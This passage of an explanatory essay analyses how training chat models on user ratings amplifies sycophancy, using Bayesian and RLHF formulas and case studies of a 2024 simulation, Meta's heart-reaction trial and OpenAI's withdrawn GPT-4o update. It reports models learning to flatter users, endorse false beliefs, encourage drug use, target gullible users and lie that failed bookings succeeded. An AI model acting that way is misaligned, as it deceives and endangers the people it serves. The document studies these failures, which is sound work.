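For a good assistant this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. For a poor one it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. A good assistant is more likely to agree, so agreement is evidence of quality. Bayes' rule says how much the user should change their mind:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{agrees})=\frac{0.5\times0.74}{0.5\times0.74+0.5\times0.56}\approx 57\%,$$

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{disagrees})=\frac{0.5\times0.26}{0.5\times0.26+0.5\times0.44}\approx 37\%.$$

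The user started at 50%. One agreement raises their opinion of the assistant a little, and one disagreement lowers it by more. This happens even though the calculation leaves out pride, annoyance and loyalty to a belief, so a user who can't check a correction is being reasonable when they rate it lower.

By the same rule, the disagreement also lowers their confidence in the claim from 80% to 57%. They take the correction seriously and still think less of the assistant, which is consistent with the finding that people can dislike evidence without shifting their beliefs away from it.

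The size of the rating gap depends on what users mean by a thumbs up. If they are rating the assistant, the figures are 57% for the endorsement and 37% for the correction. If they are rating whether the reply is right, the gap is much wider. They would give the endorsement a 92% chance of being right and the correction 43%.

Confidence matters too. The more certain the user is, the more a correction counts against the assistant:

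| User's confidence in the claim | Chance the assistant is good, after it agrees | After it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 80% | 57% | 37% |
| 95% | 59% | 25% |

A reputation for accuracy somewhat protects the assistant from low ratings when it corrects a user. If the user believes that a good assistant is right 99% of the time and a poor one 90%, the figures at 80% confidence become 52% after agreement and 44% after disagreement. The user would also think the correction was probably right. So this source of low ratings should shrink as chat models improve, at least among users who notice the improvement and come to trust them.

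### When reasonable ratings mislead

Ratings from such users could still be useful for training if the users are usually right. Suppose 80% of their beliefs are true. A good assistant agrees with them 74% of the time and a poor one 56% of the time, so if users approve of answers that agree with them, the good assistant gets more approval.

The less accurate assistant can get more approval on a subject where most users are mistaken. If users still feel 80% sure but only 30% of their beliefs are true, the good assistant agrees with them 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), while the poor one agrees 46% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4). With these assumptions, the ranking flips whenever fewer than half of users' beliefs about a subject are true. Each user is reasoning correctly from what they believe, but the more accurate assistant gets lower ratings on the subjects where people most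 need correcting.

The effect grows over repeated conversations. If the assistant disagrees with this user about three unrelated claims, each of which the user is 80% sure of, the user's estimate of the probability that the assistant is good falls from 50% to 17%. Three agreements would raise it to 70%. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang develop a related model in which people learn which sources are accurate by comparing reports with their own reasoning. In their model, small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in which sources people trust, and can leave people overconfident in their own judgement. A user with a slightly distorted view of medicine might therefore come to trust the assistant that shares the distortion.

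### Telling the explanations apart

If users mark down corrections because they can't tell that the corrections are right, letting them verify the facts should reverse the gap. In the example, the chance that the assistant is good rises to 60% once the user confirms that it was right to disagree, and falls to 20% if they confirm that it endorsed a false claim.

Weaker evidence has a weaker effect. The gap disappears when independent evidence lowers the user's confidence in their claim to 50%, and reverses below that. For a user who starts at 80%, this takes evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true. A link to a health service the user already trusts might be enough, but another paragraph of confident explanation might not be, since a poor assistant could write one too.

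If people rate corrections lower because they dislike being contradicted, they should mark down a verified correction at least as much as an unverified one. Proof doesn't make being wrong any more pleasant, and it removes the consolation that the assistant might be mistaken.

Verification isn't the only way to separate the explanations. They also disagree about good news that contradicts the user, and about bad news that doesn't:

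| Explanation | Correction the user has verified | Accurate praise for someone who underrates their own work | Bad news that contradicts no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultfinding | Penalty shrinks if the evidence is hard to dispute | Marked down | No penalty |
| Threat to self-image | Penalty remains | Welcomed | No penalty unless it reflects on the user |
| Dislike of the messenger | Penalty remains | Welcomed | Marked down |
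| Reasonable doubt | Rated above a false endorsement | Marked down | No penalty |

Praise helps separate the effects of contradiction and discomfort because it can contradict people without criticizing them. Telling a discouraged writer that their story is good contradicts them as much as telling a proud writer that theirs is bad. Self-verification theory and the reasonable-doubt explanation both predict that the discouraged writer will resist the praise.

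The story experiment by Green and colleagues already resembles this test. The flattering and critical reviews were equally far from each student's own rating, so students who judged reviewers only by that distance would have trusted both equally. Instead, students preferred the flattering reviewer. Reasonable doubt also doesn't explain why affirming one's own worth would make a critic more acceptable. If the results hold up, they indicate that people dislike criticism of their own creative work for reasons other than doubting it.

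But threat to self-image can't easily explain all of the results. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the preference for agreement was at least as large when people only imagined being in someone else's dispute and so had less to be ashamed of. People also see chatbots that share their politics as unbiased, which could result from either faultfinding or reasonable doubt.

If people rate correction lower because they reasonably doubt it, the surest users should penalize it most. In the studies that Hart and colleagues combined, however, confident people showed less preference for agreeable information, which fits the idea that people avoid unwelcome information because it makes them feel insecure. The comparison is loose, because those studies measured what people chose to read, and some used mood or anxiety as a stand-in for confidence. A chat company could test this directly by asking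 users, before the reply appears, how sure they are.

The decisive experiment would give people with the same factual misconception either an endorsement or a correction, and have a random half of each group check the answer before rating it. The check must be randomized because people who choose to look things up probably mind being wrong less than others do. If 80% of ratings are positive and correction ordinarily lowers that share by ten percentage points, the study would need roughly 2,000 people, 500 in each of the four groups, to have a good chance of detecting whether checking eliminates that drop. Detecting that it removes only half the drop would take about four times as many people.

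This experiment could mislead if participants dismiss the evidence meant to convince them. They would keep rating the correction lower, and it would look as though they disliked a correction they knew was right. The researchers would need a check that is very hard to dispute, such as running a program and watching it fail. They should also ask participants what they believe at the end, because a low rating is much stronger evidence of aversion when it comes from someone who now accepts they were wrong. Researchers could instead wait for events to settle the matter, but users would then have to return and rate the reply again.

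## How a small preference for agreement grows in training

In most of the experiments, people rated agreement only somewhat higher than disagreement, but a model trained on such ratings can still come to agree with users far more often than before. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chat model against a reward model built on human judgements.) They ask whether, in conversations where the user holds a false belief, training raises the share of replies that endorse it.

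### What training does to each reply

Training raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model near its base policy. Let π<sub>base</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the base policy gives reply *y* in conversation *x*, and let *r*(*x*,*y*) be the reward for that reply. If training strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the trained policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}.$$

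Training multiplies each reply's base probability by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, so high-scoring replies gain the most. Dividing by *Z*<sub>β</sub>(*x*), the total of these products over all replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

The number β sets how hard training pushes the model toward high rewards. When β is zero, training leaves the model unchanged. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a penalty that corresponds to a β of 10 in experiments on learning from thumbs ratings.

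The agreement gap is the average reward of replies that endorse a user's false belief minus the average reward of replies that correct it. Suppose the base policy endorses antibiotics as a cure for colds 30% of the time, the agreement gap is 0.1, and rewards vary in the same way around both averages. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by *e*<sup>β × gap</sup>. The odds start at 0.43 (0.3/0.7). With β = 10, they are multiplied by 2.72 and reach 1.16, an endorsement rate of about 54%. With β = 20, they are multiplied by 7.39 and reach 3.17, a rate of about 76%.

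The outcome depends heavily on where the model starts:

| Endorsement rate before training | After training with β = 10 | With β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

If a model almost never endorses the user's belief, training barely raises the chance that it will. Its odds of endorsing grow by the same factor as any other model's, but they start very low. A model that reliably tells people antibiotics don't work on colds, whatever they believe, is therefore fairly safe from a small agreement gap. The risk is greatest on questions where the model sometimes endorses the belief and sometimes corrects it.

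This protection is limited because the base rate depends on the conversation as well as the fact in question. A model that corrects the user in its first reply may waver once the user argues back. Companies also train in rounds. If the trained model becomes the base policy for the next round and the gap stays the same, the odds grow again, so two rounds with β = 10 have the same effect as one with β = 20. Starting from 0.1%, seven rounds with β = 10 would raise the endorsement rate above one half.

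### When agreement rises

The general result of Shapira and colleagues covers any feature of a reply. Let *g* be 1 if the reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of *g* is then the endorsement rate, and training changes it by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z_\beta(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right).$$

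This follows from the formula for the trained policy. The new endorsement rate is the base policy's average of *g* × *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> divided by its average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>. Subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance of *g* and *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, divided by the average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>. The covariance is positive when the base policy's endorsements have a larger *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, on average, than its other replies.

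Under weak optimization, meaning a small β, *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> is close to 1 + β*r*. If *p* is the base rate of endorsement and Δ is the agreement gap, the result simplifies to

$$\text{change in endorsement rate}\approx\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

So agreement rises when the agreement gap is positive and falls when it is negative. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model endorses the belief half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 10 × 0.21 × 0.1, or 21 percentage points, compared with an exact rise of 24.

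Under strong optimization, average scores can be a misleading guide to whether endorsements will become more common, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 19 endorsements in 20 score 0 and the twentieth scores 1. The agreement gap is −0.45, so weak training makes the model more accurate, and with β = 1 the endorsement rate falls from 30% to 22%. With β = 10 it rises to 76%, because the few top-scoring endorsements outweigh everything else. Training raises the rate once β exceeds about 5.9, which a company that checked only average scores would miss. Shapira and colleagues construct the reverse case, in which a few outstanding corrections eventually overcome a positive gap.

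They also analyze best-of-*N* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *N* replies. Let *U*(*y*) be the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than *y*. A reply wins if it beats the other *N* − 1, which happens with probability *U*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, and the change in the endorsement rate is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;U^{N-1}\right).$$

When training selects the highest-scoring of *N* replies, only their ranking matters. If every reply that endorses the user's belief scores slightly above every reply that corrects it, the selected reply endorses the belief unless all *N* correct it. If 30% of replies endorse the belief at first, choosing the best of four would raise the rate to 76%, however small the gap in scores. But if the scores for each type of reply follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation ten times the gap between the two averages, the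 rate would rise only to about 32%.

### From annotators' choices to the gap

A reward model gets its agreement gap from the judgements used to train it. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias in those judgements with mixed pairs, in which one reply endorses the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that an annotator prefers the endorsement. The average over all mixed pairs is

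$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{endorsement preferred})}{P(\text{correction preferred})}\right].$$

If a standard reward model fits the annotators' preferences exactly, the agreement gap equals *B*. A gap of 0.1 then means that annotators choose the endorsement over the correction 52.5% of the time. Reliably detecting a preference this small would take about 3,000 comparisons, yet in the example it raises the endorsement rate from 30% to 54% or 76%.

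The bias is toward whatever the user thinks, so balancing a dataset between opposing political views doesn't remove it. Annotators could still prefer agreement with users on both sides.

Endorsements can win most comparisons with corrections and still score lower on average in the reward model. Suppose endorsements win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because the advice there is plainly dangerous. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.1, so the reward model would favor correction on average.

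Exact fit is also hard to achieve. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap stays positive if the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. But if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by even one percentage point on average, the gap could be up to 0.11 below the bias, which is enough to cancel a bias of 0.1.

The comparisons analyzed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* suggest that annotators have such a bias. Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Annotators may like a reply that sounds supportive even if they don't share the belief stated in the prompt, or they may share the belief and think the reply is right to endorse it. The second reason should matter most when the person judging the replies also wrote the prompt, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't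 test, that this kind of data produces more sycophantic models. If they are right, thumbs ratings should have this effect, because the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt.

### The gap in existing reward models

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from tests of general knowledge and common misconceptions and added user pressure. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

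The agreement gap was positive for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the rewards favored correction on most prompts. The share of positive gaps was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions. It was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on how many gaps are positive, how large the gaps are, and how often the model already endorses each belief.

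The measured gaps may partly reflect style. One sample endorsement begins "Yes, you're basically right", while the matching correction begins "Actually, the correct answer is No". A reward model might score the first higher because it sounds encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Also, not every prompt contains a false belief. In one, the user asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue.

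The researchers then checked whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They sorted the prompts by sign and applied best-of-*N* sampling to a model other than the one that wrote the scored replies. As *N* grew, endorsements became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the replies. But the result does show that a gap measured on one model's replies can carry over to another's.

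They also compared an existing open-source model before and after reinforcement learning and found it was more sycophantic afterwards. That fits the theory, but training changes many things at once, so this one comparison can't show that the agreement gap caused the increase.

The three reward models are fairly old, and newer ones do better but still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, each only on questions it judged correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so ignorance can't explain the errors they found. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the four newer models favored it in 24%, 31%, 43% and 58% of cases, compared with 63% for an older one. The range suggests that the way a company builds its reward model greatly affects how often it favors a user's wrong answer.

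### When a thumbs signal undoes a sound one

The earlier example with Meta's weights showed that a sound reward can hold back a biased one up to a point. The formula for the trained policy adds how far the model moves on either side of that point. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.2 above endorsements, while a thumbs reward scores endorsements 0.3 above corrections. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of *w*, the combined agreement gap is

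$$\Delta=-0.2+0.3\,w.$$

The gap turns positive once *w* passes 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. For a model that starts by endorsing the belief 30% of the time, training with β = 10 gives these rates:

| Weight on the thumbs reward | Combined agreement gap | Endorsement rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 5% |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | 11% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 21% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | +0.10 | 54% |

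The thumbs reward does damage well before the balance tips. At a weight of 0.5, it leaves the model endorsing the false belief about four times as often as it would after training on the main reward alone. A company that compared the finished model only with the base policy would see a drop from 30% to 21% and might conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic. The informative comparison is with a model trained without the thumbs reward. (The next section looks at OpenAI's GPT-4o update, in which a new thumbs signal may have weakened an existing safeguard in this way.)

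Published weights are a poor guide to each reward's influence unless the rewards use the same scale. In Meta's experiments with heart reactions, the baseline model's average helpfulness score was 1.53, while its average heart score, an estimated probability, was 0.02. In a simple weighted sum, heart scores that small would hardly affect the total at a weight of 0.3.

But the tipping point of 0.67 applies only to companies that add up the rewards for each reply, and Meta didn't. On the prompts that Han and colleagues scored for hearts, helpfulness didn't count, so it could offset a preference for agreement there only indirectly, through what the model learned from other prompts.

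### What the analysis assumes

The formula for the trained policy describes an idealized optimum. Real training stops early, samples a limited number of replies and updates parameters that all prompts share. It may miss high-scoring replies that the base policy rarely produces. A habit learned on one topic may also spread to another, which the formula rules out because it treats each prompt separately. The percentages in the examples illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts for any particular product.

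In the simple results, a reply either agrees or doesn't. Many real replies fall in between, such as one saying that antibiotics might be worth asking about but usually don't help with colds. The covariance formula still works if *g* is a score between 0 and 1, but the replies no longer form two groups with a single gap between them. A model could also become more sycophantic without endorsing more false beliefs, by replacing clear corrections with vague ones that the measure still counts as corrections.

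The reward also stays fixed throughout. In practice, a company may replace its reward model after finding that the chat model has learned to exploit it, or train a new one on ratings of the latest release. The gap will widen between rounds if users get used to agreement and rate the remaining corrections more harshly, and shrink if they tire of flattery. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty, covered in a later section, that would stop training from increasing agreement.

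### When each rating stands alone

The results on annotator bias assume that the reward model learns from comparisons, not from single thumbs ratings. With unlimited data this may not matter much, because the reward model could learn the odds of a thumbs up for each kind of reply in each kind of conversation. The agreement gap would then be the difference in log-odds between endorsements and corrections. If 80% of ratings for corrections were positive, a gap of 0.1 would put the figure for endorsements at about 81.5%.

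The differences in experiments could be much larger than that. When roughly converted, the results from the live chats about personal conflicts give positive ratings of 80% for disapproving replies and 88% for sycophantic ones, a gap of 0.6 in log-odds. With β = 10 and no other reward, that gap would raise the endorsement rate from 30% to over 99%.

When users don't rate a reply, that can also widen the gap. In the earlier example, users liked both kinds of reply equally, but the positivity rates were 69% and 43%, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn a gap of 1.1. Missing ratings can't create a gap when annotators have to judge every pair.

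Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single ratings instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labeled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. The model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the difference became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

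This is reassuring about the method, but less so about thumbs ratings. The researchers chose at random which reply to keep, so every prompt was equally likely to end up with a 1 or a 0, and its topic couldn't be used to predict the label. In a live product, the topic is a much better predictor. Heart reactions at Meta clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

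A difference between topics can look like a preference for agreement. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 90% of the replies they rate in personal conversations and 60% in coding conversations, whether or not the model agreed with them. Suppose also that 80% of endorsements occur in personal conversations and 80% of corrections in coding conversations. Overall, 84% of rated endorsements and 66% of rated corrections would get a thumbs up. A reward model that ignored the topic would learn an agreement gap of about 1.0, while one that fully accounted for it would learn none. Real reward models can detect the topic but may not fully separate its effect from that of agreement. If only a tenth of the false gap remained, it would match the 0.1 in the first example.

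Jung and colleagues, who studied this mismatch, prove that the ordinary loss for predicting thumbs ratings is an upper bound on the loss used in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chat model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, so lowering the first loss tends to lower the second. But the proof requires thumbs up and thumbs down to come from the same mix of prompts. They point out that a model that is good at writing and bad at coding would get its thumbs up mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs down mostly from coding prompts.

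Their remedy gives each thumbs-down example a weight of

$$\frac{p^{+}(x)}{p^{-}(x)},$$

where *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities of the prompt among thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. A thumbs down on a writing prompt then counts for more, and one on a coding prompt for less. In one test, most of the approved replies came from one group of tasks and most of the rejected replies from another. Without the weights, training left the model worse than before at the tasks that had supplied the rejected replies. With the weights, the model improved. In a separate simulation based on helpfulness scores, adding the weights raised a small model's win rate against GPT-3.5 from 13.8% to 16.2%.

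The weights would remove much of the false gap in the coding example. They wouldn't remove a real preference for agreement, because they depend only on the prompt, not on whether the reply endorsed or corrected the user. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), which presents a newer method for learning from unpaired good and bad replies, still assumes that both come from the same mix of prompts.

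Differences between users can also distort comparisons, and they are harder to correct. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask specialized questions and like answers full of jargon. A reward model might learn to favor jargon for every user. Similarly, people who want reassurance may write most of the prompts about relationships and rate validation highly, and the reward model may then favor validation even for users who want a frank opinion.

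Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on two kinds of prompts and two rater aims, helpfulness and harmlessness. When each aim always appeared with the same kind of prompt in training, accuracy fell to just under 55% on the missing combinations, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of those combinations. The researchers had labeled every example with the rater's aim, which a thumbs log doesn't record.

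A similar problem arises when two qualities of a reply usually occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how closely truthfulness was correlated with following instructions in the training data. They then tested the reward models on examples where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on these examples fell from 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training to 57.8% when they were highly correlated. On new examples with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

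Warmth and agreement probably occur together in thumbs logs too, so a reward model could predict new ratings well without telling the two apart. Checking for this would require test conversations that separate them, such as warm correction of a false belief and curt agreement with the same belief.

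## What happened when models were trained on user ratings

Meta and OpenAI trained chat models on users' reactions and described the results. Meta's model became more cheerful, said goodbye too often and scored lower for helpfulness. OpenAI's model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. In an earlier simulation, models trained on ratings learned to encourage drug use and to lie about travel bookings.

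These cases suggest that training on ratings can make a model more validating, but none of them fully tests this. A full test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training used real users' ratings, and would measure how often each endorses false beliefs. Each case lacks part of this:

| | Real users gave the ratings | Only the use of ratings changed | Researchers measured agreement |
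|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's live trial, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes | No | Not before release |

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the process was repeated with the updated model. In the basic version, the ratings were the only reward.

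The researchers built four settings in which users would reward bad behavior:

| Conversation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Supporting the plan | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| The user asks about politics | Agreeing with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
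| The user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| The user is unsure about trying something risky | Getting the user to try it | To play down the risks |

The original model had mostly behaved well, although its agreement on politics was already high. The bad behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, and agreement on politics rose further. Google's Gemma 2 models changed in the same way, including one more than three times as large.

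The first two settings are the closest to validation. They show that if users reward validation strongly enough, training on their ratings can overcome a model's earlier safety training. A low starting rate of endorsement didn't prevent this, because the simulated users' preference was strong and the training ran for several rounds. These settings can't show whether real users prefer validation to correction, because the researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would respond.

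Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. In the conversations about harmful plans, background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the others sound advice. It still did so when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

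This happens because training can adjust the model's behavior separately for each kind of conversation. If the model can tell which users are susceptible, other users' approval of sound advice does little to protect them. The change is also hard to see in an average, because even if the model went from never encouraging these users' plans to always encouraging them, its overall rate of encouragement would rise by only two percentage points. Two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

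The simulation made it easier for the model to learn about the susceptible group than it would be in a real product, because every conversation came with a rating and a description of the user. If users rated 0.6% of replies, as in Google's coding assistant, a million replies would yield only about 120 ratings from a group that made up 2% of users. A popular chatbot would still collect plenty of ratings from such a group, but the model would have to recognize its members from what they wrote.

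Williams and colleagues used another model to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. When the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on public tests, which could give a company false confidence.

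The models in this study are now dated, and it included no real users. A study from the same period by Wen and colleagues did involve people, and found that training on annotators' judgements could teach models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. The following year, Meta and OpenAI described the results of training on reactions from real users.

### Meta's live trial

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward model described earlier (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

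| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart counts come from the live trial, while the helpfulness and safety results come from fixed sets of prompts. Because the researchers assigned users at random and changed only one weight, the increase in hearts is good evidence that training on hearts leads users to give more of them.

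The smaller increase, 9.7%, is less certain than it looks because the researchers' margin of error treats every prompt as independent, although some users probably sent many. If each user sent 11 prompts and the correlation between the same user's reactions was 0.1, the data would be equivalent to only half as many independent prompts. The 9.7% increase would then no longer be statistically significant, but the 28% increase still would be.

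The helpfulness score fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Predicted preferences between replies are more useful. If every reply scored 0.25 lower, as the average did at the higher weight, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. The same calculation gives about 52% for the lower weight.

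Han and colleagues found that the heart and helpfulness scores generally rose together, so the decline in helpfulness wasn't caused by users giving hearts to unhelpful replies. They attribute it to a limited training budget, since training a model to earn hearts leaves less of that budget for helpfulness. Training on user feedback can therefore lower a model's score on another reward even when the two rewards mostly agree. The heart and safety scores, by contrast, tended to conflict.

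### A brighter tone and needless goodbyes

Most visibly, the model's replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. When one user thanked it, the original model wished them a wonderful day, while a version trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

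Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was typing gibberish. At the rates in the table, a million replies would contain about 21,000 more goodbyes than before and receive only 280 more hearts.

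The goodbyes show how a model can learn to produce whatever tends to accompany a good rating, even if it isn't what users liked. Agreement could spread the same way if it tends to accompany hearts. The spread of agreement would be harder to notice, because a company can find goodbyes with a text search but has to check the facts to find endorsements of false beliefs.

The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Gaps like these can appear when a chat model learns to give responses that the reward model overrates, but these are small enough to be due to chance. The earlier correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts came from models that Meta hadn't trained on hearts, so it doesn't show that the reward model's predictions stay reliable once a chat model is trained to score well on them.

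### What the trial left out

Han and colleagues didn't measure whether training on hearts made the model agree with more false beliefs. Their three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so they could have tested this by asking all three the same questions, each including a mistaken belief stated by the user, and counting how often each version endorsed the belief.

The closest evidence on corrections concerns refusals, which also deny users something they want. The heart reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety violations still rose slightly, which suggests the safety reward didn't fully compensate. Factual corrections might get low scores for the same reason, but no equivalent reward offset this, except to the extent that the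 helpfulness reward favored accuracy.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. They looked at whether people were still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI, adjusting for how much they used it on the first day. When the share of a user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs down.

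This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return. Someone who arrives enthusiastic about the product may both leave more hearts and come back more often. The live trial could have tested this by comparing how many users of each version returned, but Han and colleagues report only the change in hearts. (The next section looks at longer-term outcomes.)

### OpenAI's update and its withdrawal

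OpenAI released such a model to everyone when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update changed several things at once, so it is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's trial.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI released an earlier update, known internally as GG |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI rolled out the new update, known as HH |
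| April 27 | Late at night, it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 | It began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours |
| May 2 | It published its second and more detailed explanation |

OpenAI acknowledged that HH did more than flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

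Engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful, including HH, on some users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose *New York Times* report drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Returning users had become an important measure of success for the team that ran ChatGPT.

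The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought something was wrong with it. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account makes the risk sound less obvious than its employees' account does. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it in the formal review.

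OpenAI's checks before release also included no test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

### How much the thumbs reward was to blame

OpenAI's explanation became more cautious over a week. It first wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second account, it listed several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse.

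The *Times* reported a simpler cause. Teams that examined HH found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since adding a reward for liked replies can dilute the main reward, but the two accounts differ in how much of the failure they attribute to ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", while the *Times* report came out seven months later and may reflect further investigation. But OpenAI had a reason to describe the failure as complicated, and employees looking back may have settled on an explanation that was too simple.

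Neither account compares HH with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, a comparison that would settle the matter. OpenAI says it tests many changes separately before combining them, so it could probably have run one.

The new thumbs reward also can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the version OpenAI restored. Earlier use of ratings might have contributed to GG's behavior, because OpenAI's first account described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it shapes its models. The company hasn't explained how that earlier use differed from the reward it added in April.

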